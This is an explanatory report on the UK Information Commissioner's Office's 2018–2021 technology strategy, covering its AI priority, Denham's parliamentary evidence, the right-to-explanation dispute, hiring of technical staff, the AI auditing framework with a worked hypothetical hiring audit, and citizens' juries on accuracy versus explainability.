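# The UK Information Commissioner's Technology Strategy 2018–2021 and its priority on artificial intelligence

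## The ICO, data protection law and AI before March 2018

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK, published its first technology strategy, the Technology Strategy 2018–2021, in March 2018. Elizabeth Denham, who then led the office, chose three priorities for 2018–2019: cyber security; artificial intelligence (AI), big data and machine learning; and web and cross-device tracking, which follows people's behaviour across websites and devices, usually for advertising. Two months later, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, an EU law that the UK kept after Brexit as the UK GDPR. It gave the ICO much stronger powers, including powers over kinds of AI systems that its staff had never audited.

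Denham became Information Commissioner in July 2016, when, by the ICO's own account, preparation for the GDPR was just starting. The Commissioner was a "corporation sole", a legal person made up of one office-holder, so Denham was also the chief executive. She personally held the regulator's powers and was responsible for hiring and paying staff. Under DCMS's *Information Commissioner's Office* (2018), a management agreement with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, she could not take instructions from anyone on how to regulate, although the department kept controls on her spending. Most other UK regulators have a board, as does the ICO's successor, which took over on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO's *Senior Independent Director's report* describes a separate chair and chief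 executive at the head of the new body.

### Why a data protection regulator has a say over AI

The ICO's powers over personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, apply to AI systems that process such data, although no statute put the ICO in charge of AI itself. A lender, for example, processes personal data when it trains a credit-scoring model on its customers' records and again each time it scores a new applicant, and the ICO can ask questions about both stages. The ICO's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2017 submission to the House of Lords committee of that name, links the office's interest in AI to personal data in the same way.

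Andrew Elliot, the civil servant then in charge of the Data Protection Bill, used a medical example to explain where data protection law stops applying when he gave evidence to the Commons Science and Technology Committee on 23 January 2018 (*Algorithms in decision-making*, 2018). If developers build a diagnostic system from patient records and the data it then runs on are truly anonymous, the law no longer applies; if somebody can re-identify the patients, it applies again. Denham, who gave evidence the same morning, compared data protection and the wider field of data ethics to a Venn diagram. She could judge whether a system treated a person or a group fairly, but she thought it was for public debate and Parliament to settle whether the NHS should open its records to AI research at all.

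The ICO had already shown how far its remit could go when it investigated the recent trial of a service that DeepMind, Google's AI company, provided to the Royal Free Hospital in London. Denham concluded that the hospital, not DeepMind, had broken the Data Protection Act 1998, the law then in force, and made it sign an undertaking to put matters right. The lessons she drew concerned familiar questions about handling records: openness with patients, rigorous assessment of privacy risks, contracts to stop the reuse of patient data, and audits of what happened in practice.

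### The legal tools

The GDPR added several duties that matter for AI. Denham relied most on the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written analysis of risks to people that an organisation must make before high-risk uses of personal data. The organisation must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and set out measures to address them. This duty fits AI closely because the law requires a DPIA for any systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The ICO's *Big data, artificial intelligence, machine learning and data protection* (2017) said it was "highly likely" that most big data applications using personal data would need one.

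Denham told MPs on the Science and Technology Committee that a DPIA would be the first thing her staff asked for when they audited an AI system, because it should show how the developers had satisfied themselves that their training data were fair and representative. Organisations would not have to publish it, and she did not want them to, since it might contain commercial secrets. She overstated the duty to consult the ICO, saying that anyone building a system on high-risk or sensitive data had to bring it the DPIA for comment. Elliot said later in the session that organisations had to notify the Commissioner when the assessment itself found a particularly high risk. The ICO would therefore see most DPIAs only if it asked for them.

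Data protection by design is the legal duty to build safeguards into a system from the start. This includes securing data, collecting no more of it than the task needs, and keeping datasets separate.

Article 22 of the GDPR also gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, those made with no meaningful human involvement, if the decisions had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right did not apply where the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation still had to let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The ICO gave the Lords the example of someone refused a loan on an automated recommendation from a credit reference agency. The applicant could have a person reconsider the same factors,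 though the outcome might not change. The ICO also noted that an online marketplace using AI to settle disputes between buyers and sellers might struggle to offer human review in every case, and that people could not use the right without knowing that a machine had made the decision. It was receiving very few complaints about automated decisions, and acknowledged that this could reflect either responsible use or a lack of public awareness.

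The ICO could enforce these duties by auditing organisations, ordering them to stop processing data and fining them. Denham put the new maximum fine at £17 million or 4% of global turnover, much more than she could impose before.

### What the ICO had already published

The 2017 paper on big data was the second version of a paper first published in 2014. The ICO's interim head of policy introduced the new version in March 2017 in a blog post, *AI, machine learning and personal data* (Pedder, 2017), as a reply to people who wanted new regulation for AI. Pedder argued that the methods of processing were changing but the questions were the same: whether organisations treat people fairly, whether decisions are accurate and unbiased, and whether there is a legal basis for using the data.

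The paper acknowledges that big data work can be difficult to reconcile with the GDPR. Much of this work begins with a "discovery phase", in which analysts run large numbers of algorithms over a dataset to find correlations, and only later apply the findings to individual cases. The GDPR requires many organisations to record the purposes for which they use personal data, but they may not have settled on a purpose at the discovery stage. The ICO also cited an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of 7,000 risk scores from a tool that some US states used to predict reoffending. The tool had wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals nearly twice as often as white ones. In the ICO's view, discovering such discrimination afterwards would not satisfy the GDPR, and developers would have to build ways of detecting it into their systems.

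The ICO rejected the view that data protection law could not cope with big data, which it said "is not a game played by different rules". It accepted that holding organisations accountable for how they use data was becoming more important, but it still wanted transparency, because people who do not know about the processing cannot object to it. Critics had argued that nobody reads privacy notices, so regulators should concentrate on what organisations do with data instead of what people know. The ICO's recommendations included anonymising data wherever possible and building machine learning algorithms that auditors can examine. It compared these audits to financial ones, which accountants carry out in confidence but which still reassure the public. All this was advice in a discussion paper and did not have the force of guidance or a code of practice.

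By September 2017 the ICO expected less of individuals. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but in its submission to the Lords committee the ICO in effect asked what that could mean when only a few experts could follow the mathematics. It suggested telling people about a system's likely consequences instead of its inner workings, and doubted that many could exercise their rights without an expert acting for them. Organisations would then bear more of the burden and would have to show the regulator how they had tested and audited their AI. The ICO also opposed regulating AI "as a discrete topic", because it thought the purpose and effects of a use mattered more than the technology. Denham took the same position in the Commons four months later.

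### Denham's evidence to the Commons, January 2018

Norman Lamb, who chaired the Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into bias and accountability in algorithms, asked whether the ICO and the sector regulators together provided enough oversight. Denham answered, "I do not think that we need an AI regulator", because another authority would "confuse the landscape". She described the ICO as "perhaps a first among equals" beside bodies such as the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom, because its remit covered every sector in which organisations used personal data. The government was about to set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body, with £9 million over three years. Denham did not want the Centre to make decisions, because companies would then face two sets of permissions. She said it should instead do horizon scanning and lead public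 debate.

This argument works well for the decisions that worried Denham most, in criminal justice, health, employment and housing, because nearly all of them use personal data. It is much weaker for AI that uses no personal data, over which the ICO has no authority. The division of labour was also less settled than she wished. Margot James, the digital minister, told the Science and Technology Committee that government departments would have to defer to the rulings of the new independent bodies, but a little later agreed with Denham that the centre should deliberate and not regulate.

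Denham proposed shared principles instead of a single regulator. The existing regulators would draw them up together, with input from government and the ethics centre, and each sector would turn them into its own standards. The ICO was planning to bring the regulators together to discuss AI.

Certification was meant to strengthen those standards. Under the GDPR an industry could write a code of conduct, which the ICO and the sector's own regulator would review. The ICO or an accredited third party would then check AI systems against the code and award a seal. Denham thought a scheme covering health, finance and transport at once would be unworkable and suggested starting with financial services. When Lamb asked whether an algorithm in that sector would need the certificate before anyone could use it, she replied that it "should get certification", which describes a voluntary scheme. She expected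 the best firms to seek the seal, but that leaves open what would happen with the others, presumably the firms that most concern a regulator. She also accepted that machine learning systems keep changing and need repeated review, which means a seal could go out of date while the system was still in use. The ICO had never run such a scheme and was at "the beginning stages" of working out how.

Neil O'Brien, a Conservative member, raised a suggestion from earlier witnesses that developers should publish their training data. Denham preferred different levels of transparency for different audiences. She said a person refused a loan needs an explanation they can understand, which source code would not provide: "Who wants to see code? Who needs to see code?" The regulator, however, may need to look "under the hood" at the training data, the factors programmed into the system and the question it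 was trained to answer. O'Brien pressed her on how she would weigh a company's secrets against a complainant's wish to see the data too. She said it depended on the context, but the ICO would have to give reasons that could survive a challenge in court. This approach relies on the regulator to inspect systems on the public's behalf and to understand what it finds.

Denham was strictest about systems that nobody can explain. Companies had been telling her that neural networks were beyond explanation and that regulators might as well give up. Other experts said this was a solvable engineering problem, and the ICO had begun work with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, on how to explain such decisions. Denham said that where organisations used sensitive personal data and AI to make decisions affecting people's lives, "opaque algorithms are not going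 to cut it" and would not comply with data protection law. The 2017 paper had only urged "caution" before relying on decisions that no one could explain in human terms, whereas Denham was making a claim about legality that no one had yet tested under the GDPR. She accepted that Parliament might have to settle the question.

Denham's confidence rested partly on a right to explanation, which she told O'Brien would be in UK law from May, at least "in certain cases". Scholars disagreed about whether it existed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), pointed out that the binding text of Article 22 lists human intervention, a hearing and a challenge, but no explanation. The word appears only in Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. The European Parliament had wanted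 it in the article, but the negotiators left it out. The duties to inform people under Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision, so they can cover only how a system works in general. Wachter and colleagues listed the ICO's overview of the GDPR among the sources of the mistake, and the ICO's 2017 paper also cites the recital for the right. Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), replied that Articles 13 to 15 guarantee "meaningful information about the logic involved", which amounts to a right to explanation. The EU's highest court later took a position close to theirs. In a case about an Austrian customer refused a phone contract of €10 a month, reported in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it held that people are entitled to learn which of their data were used in an automated decision and how, and that handing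 over an algorithm is not enough. That ruling came after Brexit and does not bind UK courts. In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has replaced Article 22 since February 2026, and its safeguards include giving people "information about decisions" taken about them, again without using the word explanation. Later developments have favoured Denham's reading of the law, but she presented it as settled in January 2018, when it was still disputed.

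### An auditor that had never audited an algorithm

Much of this programme depended on ICO staff being able to examine and judge AI systems. When Lamb asked about the skills of the other regulators, Denham volunteered that her own office had the same problem. It was going to audit algorithms, but she said "we have not conducted such an audit before". She would need help from academics, expert agencies and technology companies, and was considering secondments. When O'Brien asked whether the difficulty was more about resources than powers, she agreed.

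The ICO had told the Lords in September that it would have to recruit more technical experts. In January 2018 the government exempted the ICO from the usual public sector pay limits until 2020/21, but DCMS capped its pay at the market average, and the ICO had to compete for recruits with the companies whose systems they would be inspecting. DCMS forecast £20.8 million in data protection charges for 2018/19. This money had to pay for supervising every kind of organisation that handles personal data, with AI as one subject among many. The Technology Strategy was meant to address the shortage of expertise. The ICO had promised it for late 2017, but it had still not appeared on the day Denham gave her evidence.

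## The strategy of March 2018 and the people hired to carry it out

The ICO published the Technology Strategy in the first week of March 2018, at least two months later than it had promised. It had chosen its priorities before the GDPR took effect and before the Cambridge Analytica scandal put data protection on the front pages. Law firms were still presenting the strategy as news in the autumn; Reed Smith's *ICO Publishes Technology Strategy For 2018–2021* (2018) did so in October.

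### Eight goals in nine pages

The strategy supported a broader ICO plan for 2017 to 2021. According to DCMS, that plan's aims included keeping "abreast of evolving technology" and regulating cyber-related privacy issues effectively. In her foreword, quoted in ITPro's *ICO unveils new tech strategy to tackle digital hurdles* (2018), Denham wrote that new technologies now drove the most significant data protection risks to individuals, from cyber-attacks to the growth of AI. She thought the GDPR's provisions on data protection by design and DPIAs would help the ICO to regulate those risks, and that "privacy and innovation are not mutually exclusive". ITPro's *UK data watchdog draws up plans for 'data protection by design'*, published the day after the launch, reported her warning that the ICO would "fail to deliver the regulatory outcomes the public expect" unless it made staying relevant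 as technology changed a core part of its goals.

The law firm CMS summarised the eight goals and the steps that went with them:

| Goal | What the ICO said it would do |
|---|---|
| Educate its own staff about technology | Develop training suited to each level of seniority |
| Guide organisations on data protection risks | Update its guidance for the GDPR; publish reports, blogs and lessons from reported cyber breaches |
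| Inform the public about risks from technology | Spread its messages through partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Support research into risks and solutions | Give grants for research and for data protection by design; survey public concerns every year |
| Recruit and keep staff with technology expertise | Take secondees from other organisations; consider apprenticeships; set up a panel of forensic investigators |
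| Form partnerships to exchange knowledge | Create technology fellowships for postdoctoral experts; work with industry and professional bodies; hold an annual conference |
| Work with regulators abroad | Give priority to global privacy risks from new technologies |
| Explore innovative technology with organisations | Establish a regulatory sandbox |

Half the strategy dealt with the gap in expertise that Denham had described to MPs in January, since training, research, recruitment and partnerships were all ways for the ICO to learn about technology. Some of the steps were not really new. The ICO had to update its guidance for the GDPR with or without a strategy, and it had already launched a programme of grants for independent research, as Denham (2018) said in *Money, Law and Courage*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh on 14 March.

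Other promises were specific enough to check later. The ICO would create a two-year postdoctoral post to study the effect of AI on data privacy, appoint the forensic panel to support its investigations, and hold a yearly conference on data protection and technology. It would also open the sandbox, where organisations would develop products with the regulator's advice while still bound by the law. Neither CMS nor ITPro reported a budget or staffing target for these plans.

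### The three priority areas

The ICO gave AI priority because it could "intrude into private life" and use people's data to influence how they behave, according to Out-Law News' *Data protection watchdog promises regulatory sandbox for digital innovations*. Denham's evidence to MPs in January had instead been mostly about decisions on people's loans, jobs, health and housing. The concern about influencing behaviour applies to targeted advertising at least as well as to credit scoring, so it overlapped with the case for the priority on web and cross-device tracking. Nigel Houlden, the ICO's head of technology policy, came closer to Denham's evidence. According to Jocelyn Paulley, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, he said that if AI was not transparent, people would be judged without knowing how or why.

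Cyber security was easier to justify as a priority because attacks were increasing and the GDPR would require organisations to report high-risk data breaches to the ICO. The ICO was preparing to handle 30,000 reports a year. On tracking, Paulley mentions device fingerprinting among the new technologies that concerned the ICO. Fingerprinting identifies a phone or computer by its particular combination of settings, so it can be used to follow people who have deleted their cookies.

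Paulley also wrote that the ICO had highlighted AI as the most significant of the three areas, but the sentence she quotes calls it only "a priority". CMS and Out-Law News list cyber security first and report no ranking. Denham said in April that the sandbox would focus on AI applications, which may have encouraged the idea that AI was the top priority of the whole strategy.

The ICO promised to write an action plan for each priority area and to review the plans and the list of priorities every year. There is no sign that it published any of the three plans or an annual update, so it is hard to say what the ICO had committed to do about AI beyond focusing on it.

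The subjects themselves remained priorities. Mondaq's *UK Update Information Commissioner's Priorities* gives a later, much less selective list of eight areas in which the ICO intended to take "proactive action" over the following year. It includes large data breaches, AI and automated decision-making, and web and cross-device tracking, now including tracking for political purposes. The other five areas are children's privacy, facial recognition, credit reference agencies and data brokers, law enforcement data, and requests to erase data.

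### Denham's speeches and the Cambridge Analytica affair

Politics is probably on that list partly because of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy at the centre of allegations that political campaigns had misused Facebook users' data. Denham had opened an investigation into data analytics in politics in the spring of 2017, and it covered about 30 organisations. She described it in Edinburgh on 14 March 2018 without naming any of them, a few days before the Cambridge Analytica story broke.

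In *The GDPR and Beyond*, her speech at the Alan Turing Institute on 23 March, Denham used the Cambridge Analytica affair as her first example of the risks from new technology. She told the audience, "AI is not the future. It is the now." She pointed to facial recognition in law enforcement and what she called social scoring in credit and finance, and repeated the strategy's reason for making AI a priority almost word for word. Cambridge Analytica served as evidence for the strategy's broader premise that the biggest risks to personal data now came from new technology, though she did not claim it was an AI case.

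This speech was more cautious than the strategy. Denham compared new technologies to radium, which manufacturers had put in cosmetics, toothpaste and toys and were slow to withdraw even when it became clear that it might be making people ill. She still said that innovation and privacy must go together, but promised not to let the right to privacy be "carried away on a wave of progress". The comparison is a good argument for looking for harm early, but it is less helpful for the harder part of her job, deciding which uses of AI to stop.

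In April, 27 working days before the GDPR took effect, Denham addressed the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) in London. She called technology "the new spine of the ICO" and said the three priorities would shape its guidance, investigations, audits and advice. Most of what she said about Cambridge Analytica concerned her legal powers. She said her staff needed to examine systems in place and see what algorithms did with combined datasets, sometimes quickly. The GDPR would let her audit anyone who held personal data, but she said this power was "already being outpaced by technological advances in data analytics". She was pressing the government for faster access to information and a simpler warrant process with a lower threshold.

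This was a change from January, when she had agreed with Neil O'Brien that resources were more of a problem than powers. None of the strategy's eight goals concerned powers, and even with more machine learning experts, the ICO would still have had to wait for a warrant. The old law's penalties were also weak. ITPro reported that summer that the ICO's penalty for Facebook was £500,000, the most the Data Protection Act 1998 allowed.

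Denham told the IAPP that she preferred voluntary compliance, and that compulsory audits or orders to stop processing were often better sanctions than fines. Such audits and orders depend on staff who can understand the system involved, so the strategy's recruitment plans were important.

### A larger office

The ICO grew much faster than Denham expected. In Edinburgh she forecast a budget of £34 million for 2018/19, up from £24 million, and in April she told the IAPP that it would be £38 million. *The ICO is bigger and busier than ever*, the law firm Farrer & Co's commentary on the ICO's annual report, puts total spending in 2018/19 at £43.3 million, up from £27.5 million the year before. Both forecasts were too low, though her budget figures may not have covered everything, since the ICO had evidently also spent more than £24 million in 2017/18.

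Her staffing forecasts had also been cautious. In March she expected the equivalent of about 650 full-time staff in 2019/20, and in April she expected a headcount of 700 by 2020. The ICO grew from 505 people to more than 700 within 2018–19.

Much of this growth had little to do with AI. At the time of her speeches, about 200 people worked on issues raised by the public and about 60 in enforcement. The ICO had handled about 18,000 data protection complaints in 2016–17 and expected more than 24,000 in 2018–19, in addition to the new breach reports. Its audit work was small by comparison, with 24 full audits, 37 reviews of information risk and 47 advisory audits of small and medium-sized businesses in 2017–18. Farrer & Co found that the quality of initial casework had become "patchier" and attributed this to the speed of the expansion.

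The secondment programme did not obviously bring in technologists either. Denham had told MPs in January that she was considering secondments to help her staff audit algorithms. By April the programme had brought in people she described as legal staff, auditors and international liaison experts.

### New directors for technology

In August 2018 the ICO announced its first executive director for technology policy and innovation, a newly created post (Trendall, 2018, *Information Commissioner sharpens focus on technology with new management appointment*). It chose Simon McDougall, a managing director at Promontory, an IBM-owned consultancy, where he led a global privacy practice. Computer Weekly's *ICO strengthens commitment to technology and innovation* describes his task as making lawful processing of personal data a core element of new technologies and business systems.

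McDougall started in October 2018, according to CogX's speaker profile, *Simon McDougall*. An ICO annual report gives October 2019, but this must be a mistake, since he was speaking for the ICO as executive director in 2018. His directorate handled guidance, research, international activity and relations with outside organisations, and was also supposed to make the ICO more "tech savvy". In a profile for the data industry group DataIQ, McDougall named advertising technology, AI and anonymisation among his current themes, and said his work now affected whole industries, whereas as a consultant he had helped only particular companies or projects.

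Two later appointees had similar backgrounds. In November 2019 the ICO named Ellis Parry as its first data ethics adviser. Parry had run data privacy at BP and had earlier been a specialist IT lawyer at AstraZeneca, according to Daily Research News' *ICO Names First 'Data Ethics Advisor'* (2019). In February 2021 the ICO (2021) announced Stephen Almond as director of technology and innovation. Almond had worked with governments and technology firms on more flexible regulation at the World Economic Forum, and before that had led the civil service team behind a white paper on regulating new technologies. By then McDougall had become deputy commissioner for regulatory innovation and technology, according to UKAuthority's report on Almond's appointment.

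All three men had made their careers in privacy, law and policy. They knew how to regulate data or advise on it, expertise that a regulator needs at the top, but Denham had told MPs that she lacked people who could look inside an algorithm. For AI, the strategy addressed that shortage mainly through the postdoctoral fellowship.

### The AI fellowship

The first fellow was Reuben Binns, a computer science researcher at the University of Oxford who had advised public bodies, companies and the European Commission on personal data and algorithmic decisions. UKAuthority reported that the ICO hired him for two years to investigate a framework for auditing algorithms and do further research on AI. He held the post from 2018 to 2020.

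Binns later described the job in Manchester Digital's *Working for a regulator like the ICO*. On a typical day he might read a technical report on an AI system that an organisation had mentioned in its DPIA, then brief the ICO's DPIA team on the risks and on whether the proposed safeguards were adequate. He ran workshops in which data protection officers and software engineers tried to work out how to build safeguards into automated decision-making, and he had to reconcile the very different ways lawyers and technologists think. Colleagues also brought him questions about obscure technologies. To answer some of these, they had to debate basic legal points, such as whether a system held personal data at all and who was responsible for it.

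His main project was the AI auditing framework, the ICO's method for checking whether an AI system that uses personal data complies with the law. He wrote guidance for organisations and worked with the ICO's audit and investigation teams on their tools and procedures. He published some of his research while it was still in progress. In the ICO blog post *Privacy attacks on AI models* (2019), Binns and Andrew Paterson, a principal technology adviser, discussed how an AI system might reveal personal data about the people whose records had been used to train it. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, the team had to switch quickly to work on contact tracing apps, the system that Google and Apple offered for building them, and AI tools meant to predict the next hotspots.

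Binns wrote for people in the technology industry who might consider similar work, and he made it sound attractive, so his account is a poor source on the job's frustrations. It is still the best evidence that the strategy changed how the ICO worked. In January 2018 Denham had said that her auditors would ask for a DPIA first. With Binns in post, they had someone who could read it and understand the technical parts. He argued that regulators need "parity of arms" in technology expertise with the organisations they regulate, but the ICO, with one fellow and a few advisers, was far from having it.

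### Recruiting on public pay

Denham told her Edinburgh audience that the Treasury had given her flexibility to narrow the gap between the ICO's wages and those elsewhere, because "everyone is looking for data protection expertise". DCMS set a cap, arguing that a public body should ordinarily pay less than the market average. The ICO also had to consult the Treasury on its plans, controls on senior salaries stayed in place, and pay rises could not create new net costs for the Exchequer. After 2020/21 the ICO would return to normal public sector pay rules unless it negotiated something else.

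A fellowship was a sensible way around these limits. It let the fellow pursue their own research goal and see directly how organisations were using AI, which a university researcher might value more than a technology company's salary. Its weakness was that the expert would leave after two years. Binns went on to an academic career and is now an associate professor at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Reuben Binns*.

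The ICO was advertising the fellowship again by October 2020. Its advertisement, *Post-Doctoral Fellowship in AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2020), offered £48,096 a year and a civil service pension for a two-year post at the ICO's head office in Wilmslow, Cheshire. Applicants needed a relevant PhD or evidence of research activity, including publications. The fellow would develop a research goal with the head of technology policy, explain to colleagues how AI systems process personal data, represent the ICO at conferences and technical meetings, and find new areas for research.

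Nine months later the ICO advertised almost the same job. *Post Doctoral Fellowship in AI* (2021) offered a salary of £49,549 to £56,129; the minimum was 3% higher than before and the maximum 17% higher. It also allowed remote work for part of the week and mentioned several other vacancies across the directorate.

The ICO may have failed to fill the post in 2020, which would fit with the better terms, but the person it hired might have left early, or it might have wanted a second fellow. There is no sign of a named successor to Binns before 2022. The adverts don't show how many people applied or whether the salary put people off.

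The ICO also tried to hire AI specialists outside the fellowship, advertising in autumn 2021 for a principal technology adviser in AI. The ICO's *Principal Technology Advisor* (2021) lists a higher degree, a professional qualification or work experience at postgraduate level as acceptable, so people from industry could apply without having published a paper.

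## What the three priorities had produced by the end of 2021

By the time Denham left office at the end of November 2021, the ICO had published two substantial pieces of guidance on AI and a trial version of a toolkit to go with them. It had also fined several companies for poor cyber security. It had told the online advertising industry that it was breaking the law, but had not made it stop.

### The AI auditing framework

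In *A call for participation*, McDougall (2019) invited data scientists, app developers and businesses to help the ICO design the framework that Reuben Binns was developing. The ICO missed the dates McDougall set for the framework, by weeks at first and later by months.

| Step | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on the draft | By January 2020 | February 2020 |
| Final guidance | By spring 2020 | 30 July 2020 |
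| Full version of the toolkit | December 2021 | May 2022 |

The pandemic explains part of the delay to the guidance, since the ICO gave people an extra month to comment on the draft. The ICO released a first trial version of the toolkit in March 2021 and a second in July. Ropes & Gray's *UK Information Commissioner launches new version of AI and Data Protection Risk* reported the plan to finish it in December, but the consultation on the second version ran until 1 December (ICO, 2021), which left very little time to act on the comments. Halford (2022), in *The ICO launches an AI and data protection risk toolkit*, dates the first full version to early May 2022, five months after Denham left.

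The ICO's draft *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* described a framework with two parts, a set of tools and procedures for the ICO's own auditors and investigators, and guidance for organisations. The toolkit then turned the framework into a list of risks and remedies that companies could work through themselves. ITPro's *ICO launches AI risk assessment toolkit for businesses* reported the ICO's view that a company using the toolkit could have "high assurance" of complying with the law. None of this was a statutory code, so an organisation could ignore the good practice recommendations without penalty if it found another way to comply.

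Some people who responded to the draft doubted that the ICO had the power to audit algorithms. In its summary of the responses, the ICO (2020) said it believed the Data Protection Act 2018 let it recover and analyse evidence "in some cases", including the AI systems themselves. If it was right, Denham had obtained at least some of the powers she was asking for in April 2018.

### What an auditor checks

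In a hypothetical audit, an employer receives 1,000 applications for a sales job and uses a machine learning system, trained on past applicants' CVs, to decide whom to interview. The auditor begins with accountability, and so with the DPIA, which should record where the CVs come from, how the system uses them, how often it makes mistakes and where people take part in the decision. The employer should also be able to show that a less intrusive method would not have worked, and how the system's accuracy compares with that of its human recruiters. Senior managers are accountable for these judgements and cannot leave them to the engineers.

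The employer also needs a lawful basis. It might rely on its "legitimate interests", for which it must identify an interest, show that the processing is necessary and weigh the interest against the applicants' rights. It can't feed in every detail it holds about people in case something turns out to predict good sales staff. In 2017 the ICO had raised the problem of exploratory work without a fixed purpose. Its fairly accommodating answer in 2020 was that legitimate interests could cover early research with broad purposes, as long as the organisation reviewed its assessment when the purposes became clearer.

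The auditor then looks at statistical accuracy, meaning how often the system is right. Suppose the applicants belong to two groups, and a quarter of each group is qualified for the job:

| Invented CV filter | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 20 (10%) | 14 (28%) |
| Unqualified applicants invited | 60 (10%) | 6 (4%) |
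| All errors | 80 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| Total invited | 240 (30%) | 42 (21%) |

The filter is right about 90% of the applicants in each group, but the ICO's draft explains that such a figure can mislead. If 90% of emails are spam, a filter that marks every email as spam is 90% accurate but useless. The auditor would therefore also ask about recall, the share of qualified people whom the filter finds (86% here), and precision, the share of the people it picks who are qualified (77%). The employer should also decide which mistake is worse, wasting some time on an unqualified applicant or denying a qualified one the chance of a job. These figures also go out of date. If the skills needed for the job change every two years, the employer should expect to consider retraining the system at least that often.

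The check for bias shows that a qualified applicant in group B is nearly three times as likely to be rejected as one in group A, a difference that can't be seen in the 90% figure. Perhaps the training data contained too few people from group B, or past recruiters treated them unfairly and the system learned to do the same. Deleting the column that records each person's group may not help, because other details, such as attendance at a single-sex school, can indicate the group.

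How unfair the filter is depends on the measure. Outcome parity requires both groups to be invited at the same rate, which they aren't. Error parity requires equal error rates, so the filter passes if the employer counts all its mistakes together and fails if it counts only the qualified people turned away. Equal calibration requires people with the same score to be equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they are in. The table doesn't include scores, but 86% of those invited from group B are qualified, against 75% from group A, which suggests that the filter holds group B to a higher standard. These measures often conflict, so the employer has to choose between them and justify its decision.

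Even running this test raises a legal question, because the employer must know who belongs to which group. Data protection law sets no special condition for comparing men and women, but it treats religion as especially sensitive data, so comparing religious groups requires a further legal ground, such as monitoring equality of opportunity. That ground covers testing the filter, but not using someone's religion to adjust the decision about them.

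For security, the auditor would trace the copies of the CVs that developers make while cleaning the data and training the system, since each copy adds to the risk of a breach. The trained system can also leak information. In a "membership inference" attack, somebody queries a system and looks for unusually confident answers, which suggest that a person's record was in the training data. Such an attack on the CV filter might reveal who had applied for a job. In a related attack on a facial recognition system, researchers reconstructed faces from the training data well enough for people to match them to individuals with 95% accuracy. Data minimisation, the duty to use no more personal data than necessary, limits what a leak can expose.

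Applicants keep their individual rights throughout. The employer must tell them that it will use their CVs to train the system, and must be able to find and correct their data if they ask. The ICO suggested testing this with dummy requests.

Finally, the auditor asks whether any human review is meaningful. If a recruiter approves whatever the filter recommends, the decision still legally counts as solely automated and the safeguards of Article 22 apply. The recruiter must be able to overrule the filter without being penalised. They should also consider something the filter did not use, such as how well the applicant writes, because a recruiter who sees only the same data may not count as a real reviewer.

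This is a practical list, and a large advance on January 2018, when the ICO had never audited an algorithm. But it sets no limits, so the employer can't use it to determine whether rejecting 28% of one group's qualified applicants and 10% of the other's is unlawful. The employer sets its own tolerance, and the auditor has to judge whether it was reasonable.

### How the consultation changed the guidance

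The ICO received 65 responses. Of the 35 whose sector it knew, 20 came from private companies, two from public bodies and one from the third sector. The ICO conceded several points, most importantly on DPIAs. In the draft, the ICO had said that the law required one whenever organisations used AI to process personal data. Respondents said this was wrong, and the ICO changed this to "the vast majority" of such systems, with a written justification in the other cases.

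The ICO also stopped using the word "trade-offs", which might have suggested that a company could give up one legal duty to meet another, and removed a mathematical example of how to balance competing interests because readers had found it impractical. Companies that supply AI models to others had to assess and reduce the risk of exposing personal data, but no longer had to guarantee that it would never be exposed. The ICO used "must" for legal duties and "should" for good practice. It did not change its position on facial recognition, and rejected the argument that a "faceprint" is not personal data because only one system can read it.

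Most of these changes made the guidance more accurate about the law, and several also made it less demanding. In her foreword to the final text, quoted in Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on AI*, Denham wrote that the underlying data protection questions were much the same even for the most complex AI project. The ICO had been arguing this since 2017.

### Project ExplAIn and the citizens' juries

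The ICO's other main piece of AI guidance began with a government-commissioned review rather than the Technology Strategy. In October 2017 the review recommended that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute develop a way of explaining AI decisions, and the government formally gave them the task in April 2018. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn* (2019), the interim report, fairly describes the work as an "opportunity" to address the strategy's AI priority. The strategy gave the project a place in the ICO's plans, but the project would probably have gone ahead anyway.

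To find out what the public wanted, the ICO and a patient safety research centre in Manchester commissioned two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, in February 2019. The organisers chose 36 jurors from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England, including in their attitudes to automation, and paid them £500 each for five days. The jurors heard from experts on the law and the technology, with one witness arguing for accuracy and another for explanation. They then considered four situations and voted on which of three imaginary AI systems the organisation should use. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report the votes:

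| Use of AI | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

None of the jurors thought that every AI decision needed an explanation. In the medical cases, they wanted the right answer quickly and thought an explanation could come later or would be of little use. One group wrote of the kidney patients, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". For jobs and criminal justice, jurors wanted people to be able to challenge a decision, learn from it and check it for bias. The two juries differed only on recruitment, where Manchester split evenly between the three systems and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors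 chose the middle one.

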